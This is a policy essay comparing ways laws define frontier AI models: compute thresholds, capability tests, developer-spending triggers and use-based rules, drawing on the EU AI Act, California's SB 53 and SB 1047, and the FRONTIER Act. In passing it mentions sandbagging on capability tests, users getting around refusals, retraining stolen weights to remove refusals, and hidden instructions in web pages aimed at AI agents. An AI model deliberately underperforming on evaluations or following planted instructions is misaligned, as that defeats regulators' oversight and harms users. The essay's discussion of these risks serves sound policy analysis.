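| Executive Order 14110, main definition | It performs very well, or easily could, at tasks that seriously threaten security | Only if officials change their view of "high" performance |
| Frontier Model Forum | It has a named capability that could create unacceptable risk without safeguards | Only if someone revises the list |

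The choice between an absolute and a relative test of capability matters most for models that trail the leaders. Suppose the best model of 2026 can coach a novice through making a pathogen. In 2028 a smaller company releases a model with the same abilities, but by then a dozen others are far ahead. A purely relative test covers the 2026 model but not the 2028 one, although both would be equally useful to a terrorist. The relative test can also cover too much. Some model is always the most advanced, so the test covers at least one even when no model can do anything dangerous.

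Covering the most capable model, even if it is harmless, is easy to defend if the purpose is to examine models that nobody yet understands. The Institute for Law and AI calls this an "epistemic" element of a definition, and compares it with American chemicals law. The Toxic Substances Control Act has special rules for any "new chemical substance", meaning one not on a list the Environmental Protection Agency keeps. A frontier AI law could similarly stop covering models as regulators became familiar with them.

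Excluding a model that trails the frontier is harder to justify if the model is still dangerous. If a frontier law stops covering such a model, another law must already be in place to cover it. By 2028, defenders' better models could plausibly offset the danger in software, where a program's owner can use a stronger model to find and repair flaws that a weaker one could exploit. This is much less plausible for pathogens, because a better model does not by itself produce and distribute a vaccine.

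An absolute test would cover the 2028 model but, like a fixed compute threshold, would reach more small companies and universities over time. That is acceptable if the aim is to prevent the harm, but the category would no longer be the short list of leading companies that several legislatures said they wanted.

### How the EU combines capability and compute

The EU has made the most developed attempt to use both capability and compute. The legal test is capability, as the European Commission's *Article 51* page shows. A general-purpose model has "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties, if the model has high-impact capabilities. Compute serves only as evidence, through a *rebuttable presumption* that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities.

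The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission intends to apply the test. The guidelines do not bind developers or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. For example, a company that expects its next model to take 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP should make that estimate before the main training run begins. Its notification to the Commission must give the figure to two significant digits and describe how the company estimated it.

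When it notifies the Commission, the company can argue that its model will not be among the most advanced. It should send benchmark results or, if the model is unfinished, forecasts based on how performance has grown with scale. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's design, size and training data, and the tools the model will be able to use. The company bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the case is easier to make for a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than for one trained with 9 × 10^25.

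Safeguards do not exempt a model. A company may have trained its model to refuse all questions about pathogens, but the Commission will treat the refusals as a way of meeting the company's duties. The 2023 executive order had the same rule. This rule makes sense for a definition based on capability, since users often find ways around refusals, and anyone who steals the model's parameters can train it to stop refusing.

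The company's extra duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, and end only on the day the company learns that the Commission has accepted it. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for instance if later training makes the model much stronger than forecast.

The European Commission may designate a model below 10^25 FLOP on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and must apply the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. According to the text that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes online, these include the model's parameters, training data, compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, and number of users. The Commission says that autonomy and the use of tools can be decisive for models that run AI agents. According to the Commission's Article 52 page, a developer with new reasons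 can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

Designation only partly solves the problem of dangerous models that are far behind the leaders, because it requires capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Such a model would not meet the capability criterion, even if it could help someone create a dangerous pathogen. The Commission would have to rely on "impact", and nobody yet knows whether that term covers a model with few users and one dangerous capability.

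The scheme also depends on compute more than its wording suggests. On the Commission's reading, developers currently have to notify it only on the basis of compute. If a company trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that turned out to match the best in the world, the model would have high-impact capabilities and the extra duties would apply immediately. But the company would not have to tell the Commission, which would have to find out for itself.

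The Commission has made a similar compromise in deciding which models are "general-purpose". The statutory test is whether a model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission concluded that it could not feasibly list those tasks, so it chose as an indicator training compute above 10^23 FLOP, combined with the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video. Capability can still override the number in exceptional cases. For example, a model trained only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training used 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. The Commission used a compute threshold as a starting point even though the statute already contained a capability test, which suggests that the two approaches are more compatible in practice than the debate implies.

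### The Commission's unused power to move the threshold

A relative test needs a compute threshold that keeps up with the leading models. Otherwise the law presumes that models are still among the most advanced after newer ones have overtaken them. EU legislators foresaw this, so Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary through *delegated acts*, which are rules that amend parts of an EU law without a new vote on the whole law. The Commission can also use them to add benchmarks, and a separate power lets it revise the Annex XIII criteria.

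In July 2025, before the duties applied, the chairs of the group that drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice published a statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold, set up a fast way to contest the presumption, and explore thresholds related to capability.

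France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, but their reason was to reduce the burden on local companies. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the legal news service MLex that the Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital law. That package, the Digital Omnibus, left the threshold unchanged. The technology trade group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained to Euronews (2025) that the Commission had missed a chance to raise an "outdated" figure.

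By early 2026 the Commission had made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year and had put the criteria for systemic risk among the items to postpone, according to an internal note summarized in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission thus put the threshold ahead of the part of the law that deals more directly with capability. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change and that tens of models might soon pass the threshold. On July 27, 2026, Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25.

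The power to update a definition therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Until the Commission does, developers of ordinary models above 10^25 FLOP must argue case by case that their models should be exempt. The delay became more expensive for them on August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties that apply to models covered by the definition. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

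### Turning capability into a score

Using capability to decide who has legal duties requires a way to measure it. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes a method designed for the Commission's research service. The method tests each model on a set of benchmarks and combines the results into one score. It weights the results using principal component analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a few underlying factors that explain most of the differences between models' scores. In earlier research that the proposal builds on, three factors explained 97% of the variation.

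A *reference model* then sets the bar:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the model's score on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. The model has high-impact capabilities if its S is at least as high as the reference model's. Suppose four benchmarks cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, with weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. If the reference model scores 70, 50, 75 and 90, its total is 69. A new model that scores 75, 60, 60 and 85 has a total of 69.5, so it passes, although it is worse at mathematics and programming. To save effort, evaluators can skip the remaining benchmarks if a model does badly enough on individual ones.

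Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, as the reference model for their demonstration, but left the regulator to choose the model for actual use. If the regulator kept GPT-4o, the test would be absolute, with a fixed standard that a great many models had already met by late 2026. If it replaced the reference model at each of the six-monthly updates they recommend, the test would be relative, and its standard would rise as frontier models improved.

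The method measures general ability, which is what Article 3(64) is about. It does not measure whether a model can help with a pathogen or a cyberattack, so a legislature with an absolute definition would need different tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that coding benchmarks are of little use for assessing biological abilities. They also warn that the underlying factors may shift as models and benchmarks change, and they want any policy that uses their method to be able to replace it.

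Critics of capability definitions have good reason to worry about the quality of capability tests. A low score may mean that the model is weak, or that the testers did not know how to get its best performance. Developers would also have a motive to *sandbag*, or make a model do worse on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose countermeasures, and suggest that the regulator could keep some benchmarks private so that the questions do not end up in training data. The Commission's new powers also help, since it can now obtain access to a model and evaluate it independently of the developer.

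The harm done by unreliable capability tests depends on who bears the burden of proof. In the EU, the law covers a large model until its developer produces convincing evidence that the model's capabilities are limited, so unreliable tests result in too many models being covered. If a law instead applied only after a regulator had shown that a model was dangerous, the same tests would leave dangerous models out. Supporters of capability definitions can accept that the tests are immature and still defend the EU's approach, but they need something like a compute threshold to decide which models are presumed to be covered.

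Timing causes a similar problem, because nobody can fully test a model before it exists, and some abilities come to light only after release. EU legislators acknowledged this in the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*. A developer can estimate a model's abilities earlier by forecasting results or testing a partly trained model. Signatories to the EU's code of practice commit to brief evaluations at set points, which they may define by the compute used so far. These methods are good enough for duties that begin at release, such as publishing test results. A law that also contains duties for the training run, such as protecting the parameters, needs a second criterion that a developer can apply in advance.

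### Who would write and update the definition

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, wants Congress to direct experts at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to define frontier models by the capabilities that matter for the risks these laws address. CAISI would consult the private sector and update the definition regularly. Maldonado proposes this partly to stop the state, federal and European definitions from drifting further apart.

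The proposal combines a relative test with an absolute one. Maldonado wants the category to stay small and represent "today's technological frontier", but also to follow the capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. If 50 models could one day help a novice build a weapon, CAISI would have to give up one of these aims. Congress would do better to make that choice itself than to leave it to a standards body. It would also need an interim rule until CAISI finished its work, most obviously a compute threshold.

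An agency can usually change a definition faster than a legislature can, and past experience suggests that it may have to. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many millions of theoretical operations they could perform per second. According to the Institute for Law and AI, ordinary commercial computers soon reached the limit. The Clinton administration raised it repeatedly, but the measure eventually became useless, which left the controls ineffective for several years. Power to change only the threshold would not have been enough, because the agency also needed to replace the measure.

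American agencies are not especially fast either. They generally have to publish a proposal, take and answer comments, and then wait before the rule takes effect, a process that can last from several months to several years. White House review of an important rule typically adds several months. Congress can shorten these steps by statute, and would have to if it wanted the definition to keep pace with new models.

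Lawsuits are another source of delay, particularly when a law defines capability in vague terms. Companies can argue for years about what counts as a "high level of performance", but they have less to argue about when the threshold is a number of operations. The Institute for Law and AI illustrates the danger with a dispute over the phrase "small electric motor". In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the phrase included motors of up to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be "small". The department won in 2011 because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so a court today would decide for itself which reading was better.

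Congress can avoid much of this risk by stating explicitly that an agency may define the term. A narrow authorization could let the agency change the compute figure but not switch to another measure. Opponents might object that a very broad one gives away Congress's lawmaking power. That objection rarely succeeds under current doctrine, which requires only that Congress supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground in only two cases, both in 1935, though some commentators expect it to become stricter. Maldonado's formula, which ties the definition to the risks named in the law, would give an agency much more guidance than an instruction to define "frontier model" as it saw fit.

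President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a voluntary testing scheme that leaves still more to official judgment. The president told several agencies to develop a classified process for testing AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model still in development qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

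This is an absolute capability definition, limited to one kind of danger. One advantage of its secrecy is that a developer cannot train a model to fail a test it has never seen. Lawyers have mostly pointed to the drawbacks. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body. Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects the process to operate as a classified intelligence function without public rulemaking. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the government could widen or narrow the category without notice. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* adds that developers may not know where the threshold lies until the NSA decides.

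These drawbacks are tolerable in a voluntary scheme. The order rules out any mandatory license, so a company that guesses wrongly about whether its model meets the definition breaks no rule. If a law imposed compulsory duties, the same arrangement could expose a company to fines under a definition it could not read.

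## The case for regulating large developers instead of large models

Compute and capability tests both classify models, and a company comes under the law because it has built a model that meets the test. Some legal writers instead want the law to identify the organizations doing the most advanced AI development and address any risky activity by them, even when no single model is the source of the risk. They call this *entity-based regulation*, where an entity is a company or a group of closely related companies.

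The main statement of the idea is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked at the White House and then at OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published the paper. Its sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the figure only as an illustration, and say that a legislature could count spending on computation alone.

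### Risks that belong to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe several dangers that do not come from a model's features. A laboratory might discover a training method that produces far more capable models from the same amount of compute, but guard it so badly that a foreign government steals it and trains a powerful model of its own. Rules about handling models would not have helped, since the laboratory may have handled all its own models correctly. A company might also fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent such failures.

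Other dangers come from combining models. A company may own a highly capable AI agent from which it has removed all sensitive biological data, and a much weaker model that still has the data. Each might pass a safety test alone, but together they could help someone make a weapon. A company could also run hundreds of small models in parallel on one task, each far below any compute threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. American law regulates medicines mainly product by product, because what a maker does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous. A bank's products depend on how well the bank is run from day to day, so many banking rules depend on the institution's size and type. AI services are closer to banking in this respect. Users keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards, and attackers hide instructions in web pages for AI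 agents to read, so a safe service may be unsafe a month later if its developer stops monitoring it. The comparison works less well for a model whose parameters the developer has published, because anyone can run a copy and the developer has about as much control over it as a drug company has over a pill it has sold.

These examples are good reasons to impose some duties on the whole company, but much weaker reasons to choose companies by their spending. A legislature could cover every developer that has trained a model above 10^26 operations and regulate that developer's security, hiring and internal use of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a hybrid would keep many of the benefits of their approach, and call it a sensible intermediate step. California has partly adopted this approach. Its law is triggered by training compute, but the California Department of Technology's *Transparency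 in Frontier AI Act* page directs developers to a state office that receives summaries of the catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

### Spending as a trigger

The argument for a spending trigger therefore depends on whether spending is easier to define than training compute, and whether it stays useful for longer.

A trigger based on a developer's spending avoids the problem of deciding where one model ends and the next begins. Large training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy, and under a compute threshold a regulator has to decide whether the lost work counts. If future models keep learning after release, the total might have to include all the computation used to run them. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a covered model that discovers a better design, which the developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. The regulator would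 have to decide whether the new model is covered because of its origin. Under a spending trigger, none of these answers affects whether the law applies. The company could report on all its systems at regular intervals, and on any major decision in between, without anyone ruling on what counts as a "new" model.

A spending trigger also avoids giving companies a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities. Under a capability trigger, finding one would bring a company under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan take this problem seriously because most of what the public knows about these risks comes from the large developers.

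But spending is also hard to measure. A company may use the same chips to train models at night and serve customers during the day, and may pay its researchers largely in shares. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause counts only work aimed at models with abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", a phrase that would lead to legal disputes. A draft statute by Ball relies on standard American accounting rules and counts spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier research. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, by contrast, counts all money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company's accountants treat it. That would include a carmaker's spending on self-driving software and a laboratory's spending on safety testing.

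Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company trigger to need less frequent revision because the group of leading companies, which they put at five to ten in the United States, changes more slowly than the technology. This is plausible for the list of companies but less so for the $1 billion spending threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting chips for 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, so $1 billion would have paid for 14 such runs. Salaries and failed experiments use up much of a real budget, but a laboratory could still train a model well above the American compute threshold while spending far less than $1 billion in a year. As computation gets cheaper, developers can train larger models without reaching a fixed spending threshold.

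### How American laws measure the company

American legislators have used company size mainly to exempt smaller developers from the heavier duties. In California's SB 53, for example, amendments added an annual revenue test of $100 million to the existing compute test to avoid overburdening smaller startups, according to one Assembly committee analysis. A later Assembly analysis reports that the figure rose to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. The same round of changes removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill, along with the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions.

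The final law defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue tests (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

The legislature says it wants this tier to cover "well-resourced" developers. When the California Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must prefer tests that are simple, that a company can apply before it starts training, and that outsiders can verify. Revenue is a simple test, and a company can apply it before training because it knows in January what it earned the previous year. Outsiders will find it harder to verify, since many private companies do not publish their accounts. Revenue can also understate a developer's resources, because investors may give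 a laboratory billions of dollars before it has anything to sell.

The $100 million compute-cost test that New York dropped from its RAISE Act measured the cost of training a single model, not the company's total budget. A company spending $5 billion a year could have avoided coverage under the law if each of its models cost $90 million to train.

The FRONTIER Act has the most complex company tests. A frontier developer and its affiliates must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the preceding 36 months to enter its large tier. Both thresholds are much higher for the very large tier. Regulators would recalculate the figures on the first day of every month, whereas California checks once a year, based on the previous calendar year.

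The difference matters for a fast-growing company. Suppose a frontier developer has spent $2 billion on AI, earned only $30 million up to the end of 2026, and then earns $50 million a month throughout 2027. It would enter the FRONTIER Act's large tier on February 1, 2027, if the act were in force by then. It would not become a large developer in California until January 1, 2028.

The FRONTIER Act requires every developer of a frontier model, however little it spends, to publish a report when it deploys one and to notify the government of serious safety incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Co-sponsor Scott Franklin praised the bill for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments" in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026),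 but that is true only of the upper tiers.

The bill also focuses more on models than Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument would suggest. Its list of reportable incidents includes the theft of a frontier model's parameters, but not the theft of a training method. Even a laboratory in the very large tier might have nothing to report if a foreign government stole its training method.

### Two companies under each test

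A hypothetical laboratory has raised $3 billion from investors and trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It spent $1.5 billion on AI research last year. Over the past three years it has spent $2.2 billion and earned $30 million, $20 million of it last year. A hypothetical retailer, by comparison, has annual revenue of $40 billion and spends $200 million a year on AI. It has trained a modest general-purpose model with 4 × 10^24 operations to answer customers' questions and write product descriptions.

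| Test | Laboratory | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million a year | Outside | Inside |
| AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Inside | Outside |
| Training compute above 10^26 operations | Inside | Outside |
| SB 53, large-developer tier (compute and revenue) | Outside; basic duties only | Outside |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier (compute, revenue and spending) | Outside; basic duties only | Outside |

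If the purpose is to find whoever is building the most powerful models, a revenue test alone wrongly includes the retailer and excludes the laboratory. The spending and compute tests classify both correctly. The two statutes correctly leave out the retailer, but they also exempt the laboratory from their heavier duties because its revenue is still too low. The FRONTIER Act does so even though the laboratory has spent more than twice the required amount.

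The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation uses a similar invented company, Unicorn AI, to explain its August 2026 blueprint for a federal law. Unicorn is a newly funded spin-out from Google DeepMind that spent well over $100 million on training in the previous year and plans a training run at four times the compute threshold. Those two facts would bring it under the law, and its engineers and lawyers could tell that without asking a regulator. A test combining compute and spending would also cover the laboratory in the table, which suggests that the revenue test is the biggest flaw in the American definitions.

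Adding a company test to a compute test narrows a law if a developer must meet both, and widens it if meeting either is enough. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require both, so they do not cover a company that spends billions on AI but runs swarms of smaller models, which is one of the cases Ball and Ramakrishnan most want to include. A legislature persuaded by their argument would cover developers that meet either test, or drop the compute test entirely.

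### The California Report's comparison

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, were more doubtful about judging developers by their size. Governor Newsom had asked for expert advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, and their report appeared nearly three weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper. It compares thresholds based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of building the model (including training compute), the model's properties (such as its results in risk evaluations), and the model's impact (such as its number of users).

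Bommasani and colleagues consider generic developer-level thresholds generally undesirable in today's AI industry. A laboratory with a hundred employees can build one of the world's best models, while a supermarket chain with a hundred thousand may only be experimenting with AI. Of the measures of cost, they find training compute the most attractive for now, but for most purposes they would combine it with something else. They see promise in thresholds based on risk evaluations and observed impact, which are closer to a safety law's purpose, but find both hard to use because risk evaluations are still immature and a developer cannot count a model's users before releasing it.

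Bommasani and colleagues' objection to generic company thresholds applies fully to revenue and headcount. It applies less to Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, because money spent on advanced AI research is specific to AI and is itself a kind of cost. Bommasani and colleagues also mention that American law already uses a company threshold for banks. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gives closer scrutiny to banks with at least $250 billion in assets. The success of size thresholds in banking is a weak reason to use revenue for AI, because a bank's assets are a reasonable guide to how much damage its collapse would do, while a retailer's revenue is unrelated to the damage its chatbot could do.

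Bommasani and colleagues do not think one threshold will suit every duty. They want legislators to state a policy's purpose before choosing what to measure, and to keep the burden on each company proportionate to the risk. They also want a way to replace a measure when it stops working. The FRONTIER Act would require reviews at least every two years, but these could only raise the existing compute, revenue and spending figures, not replace the measures.

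Scott Singer, a lead writer of the California Report, also led *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice. It lists which companies the law should cover among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The report describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence. The companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and gives public bodies the means to check.

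If the law's purpose is to produce evidence, it should cover the companies that have the most to disclose. That favors a threshold based on research spending over one based on revenue, since the laboratory in the table would know far more about advanced AI than the retailer. The report also says that California will have to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research. Much of the relevant evidence would then come from a company's experiments and its internal use of unreleased models, before the public had seen any new product. This supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's emphasis on the company, although the two works are not wholly independent because Ball served on the report's advisory group.

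### Wealth, danger and corporate structure

A company can spend heavily on AI and still build mediocre models. Suppose a telephone company spends $1.2 billion in a year on a general-purpose model that is two years behind the best. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause would cover the company, which makes the clause over-inclusive if the reason for the law is that covered companies are dangerous.

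Ball and Ramakrishnan's own reason is mostly different. They think the chief task of a frontier AI law, at least for now, is to help the public and policymakers find out how large the risks are. Asking the telephone company for a yearly disclosure for that purpose would be a small burden, even if the disclosure revealed little. But they deliberately leave the duties open, mentioning possibilities from disclosure to the kind of constant inspection that nuclear power plants undergo. A large research budget could hardly justify constant inspection without evidence about what the company had built.

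Companies can also restructure to stay below a spending threshold. A developer that expects to spend $1.5 billion could divide the work between two subsidiaries that spend $750 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic. Banking rules can depend on whether companies are under common control, and labor law can treat closely linked firms as a single employer. They add that an attempt to split up a frontier company would be obvious because there are so few of them.

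That is convincing for simple cases, if the statute defines the group properly. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both add affiliates' figures together, but the FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is otherwise linked to it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent company that owns its AI subsidiary directly, which is the most ordinary arrangement. A court might well read the words more generously, but Congress could easily fix them. Ball's draft statute covers both direct and indirect control, and treats a 25% share of the votes as control.

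Partnerships are harder to classify under a rule based on the developer. A cloud company might own 20% of a laboratory, supply nearly all its chips and use its models throughout the business. Under Ball's draft, the two would count as one group only if the cloud company had a "controlling influence" in some other way, which the companies could dispute for years. A compute test classifies the model regardless of who owns the laboratory, although someone still has to decide which company is the model's developer.

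The most serious objection to regulating only large developers is that a small company could build a dangerous model. A firm of 40 people might spend $80 million on a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, much of it on virology. The firm would fall outside every revenue and spending tier, and its model would fall below the American compute threshold. If the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the firm's small size would not reduce the danger.

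Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, and that a law aimed at large developers would then be inadequate alone. They still think it would be necessary, because the leading companies would keep creating new risks. They admit that they have no very good answer for the smaller developers. A second set of rules aimed at companies might work while only a manageable number of firms could build such models. After that, they suggest, governments might have to restrict who may possess or use the models, which would seriously limit personal liberty and might well fail unless other countries did the same. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, which would help against attacks regardless of which company built the model used.

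## The case for regulating uses instead of models

Tests of compute, capability and company size all pick out certain models or developers before anyone uses the models. Some critics oppose singling out any such group because they think harm depends on how and where people use an AI system. They would instead set rules for particular uses, such as diagnosing patients or screening job applicants, and apply them to every system used that way, whatever its size. Ball and Ramakrishnan's Carnegie Endowment paper takes a milder position, giving rules on uses a role in frontier AI law but a smaller one than rules on companies.

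Governor Newsom drew on the critics' view when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

### What SB 1047 would have covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have treated a model as a "covered model" only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that owned its chips would therefore have had to count what it would have cost to rent them.

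The cost condition limited the bill's scope from the start. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would have cost about $84 million and been exempt. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, stressed that the condition would exempt most smaller startups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

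The bill also set a cost condition for fine-tuning, which produced a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The drafters put the same cost condition in the clause on "derivatives", the less heavily fine-tuned copies that the original developer had to consider in its safety plan. Read literally, the clause excluded a copy that someone had fine-tuned for $50,000, even if they did so to remove the model's safeguards.

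A state agency would have set the compute thresholds from 2027, and the dollar thresholds would have risen with inflation. The definition did not depend on a model's purpose. Unlike the later SB 53, it did not require the model to be general-purpose, so a large and expensive enough weather model would have qualified.

### The veto message

Newsom (2024) told the state senate that the key question was whether to regulate models by their cost and computation, or by their actual risks regardless of either. He argued that the bill covered too little, because smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the large ones, or more so, and the public could get a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. The bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical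 decisions or handled sensitive data.

Only the second complaint supports regulating uses. If a small model can help design a pathogen, the obvious remedy is to cover that model too, for instance with a capability test.

Newsom's second complaint, about high-risk settings, fits some harms much better than others. A hospital that lets a model choose treatments creates a risk that a shop using the same model to write product descriptions does not. But SB 1047 was about "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. A terrorist asking a chatbot for help at home is not working in a high-risk setting in Newsom's sense. The bill placed its duties on the developer because the terrorist may be using the same model as the shop.

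Newsom agreed with the critics only in part. He shared Wiener's view that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wanted "proactive guardrails" based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He also pointed out he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days.

### Motors, hammers and seeds

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the research group Google Brain, argued for regulating uses at a US Senate forum in December 2023. In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, he compared large AI models to powerful electric motors. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than the 2-horsepower motor in a blender, but either could run a dangerous medical device or the equipment in a bioweapons laboratory. Governments therefore regulate medical devices and weapons, not motors. Ng added in a TIME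 magazine article against SB 1047 in August 2024 that a motor manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will put its product in a bomb.

Ng accepted some distinctions based on size. He wanted stricter rules for applications that reach many people, since a chatbot that misinforms 100 million people does more harm than one that misinforms 100. These rules would depend on a service's audience rather than a model's training.

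Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, made a similar argument for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm. Perault points out that murder is illegal whatever the weapon, and that no special body of law governs how manufacturers make hammers. American lawmakers likewise regulated what people did with the internet's basic protocols, not the protocols themselves. Perault proposes funding to train prosecutors to apply existing fraud, civil rights and consumer protection laws to cases involving AI. The firm has an interest in the outcome because it invests in startups that rules on model development might burden.

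A speaker on an a16z podcast in January 2026 also argued that legislators can specify a harmful use, whereas a law on AI development has to describe the technology, and past descriptions of AI soon looked silly. The history of compute thresholds gives this argument some support, but lists of uses can go out of date too, as the EU discovered.

Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, published in *Fortune* in May 2026, objected to regulating AI based on its capabilities. The comparison with criminal justice works better against a ban on capable models than against a duty to test them or report on them, because such a duty is much milder than imprisonment.

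*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful version of the case. A program that ranks job applicants has one task, so a regulator can test how well and how fairly it does that task. A general-purpose model may write children's stories, draft contracts and debug software. These uses have no common purpose and few common risks, but they share the model's technical features, such as its size and training compute. Rules for the model as a whole therefore tend to rely on those features, and Wang and colleagues call such rules broad in scope but shallow in substance. Testing the model alone has the same weakness, because the model's effects also depend on who uses it and how an organization has set it up.

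They also warn that companies may respond to technical definitions by changing technique. EU rules on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA technology, in which scientists combine DNA from different sources. Seed producers responded by using chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations, which may be just as risky. A developer could similarly respond to a compute threshold by finding a way to build an equally dangerous model with less compute.

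### How the EU came to regulate models as well as uses

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, was close to what these critics want. It sorted AI systems mainly by intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and placed strict duties on "high-risk" ones, including hiring, credit scoring and border control. Chatbot providers had to ensure that users knew they were talking to a machine, and most other systems had no new duties. Neither training compute nor model size affected a system's category.

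General-purpose models fit this scheme badly. Suppose a developer sells access to a model that answers questions on any subject, and a recruitment firm builds it into a tool that ranks job applicants. Only the firm's purpose is high-risk, so the firm becomes responsible for the quality of the training data and for technical documentation, although it has never seen the data and cannot retrain the model. The developer could meet both obligations, but it has no comparable duties because it did not intend the model for hiring.

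OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the EU's institutions were still negotiating the AI Act. CSIS describes the following year as a scramble to adapt the Act to generative models. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for the developers of "foundation models". France, Germany and Italy resisted this in late 2023 and preferred codes of conduct. That December, negotiators agreed on a separate set of rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those with systemic risk.

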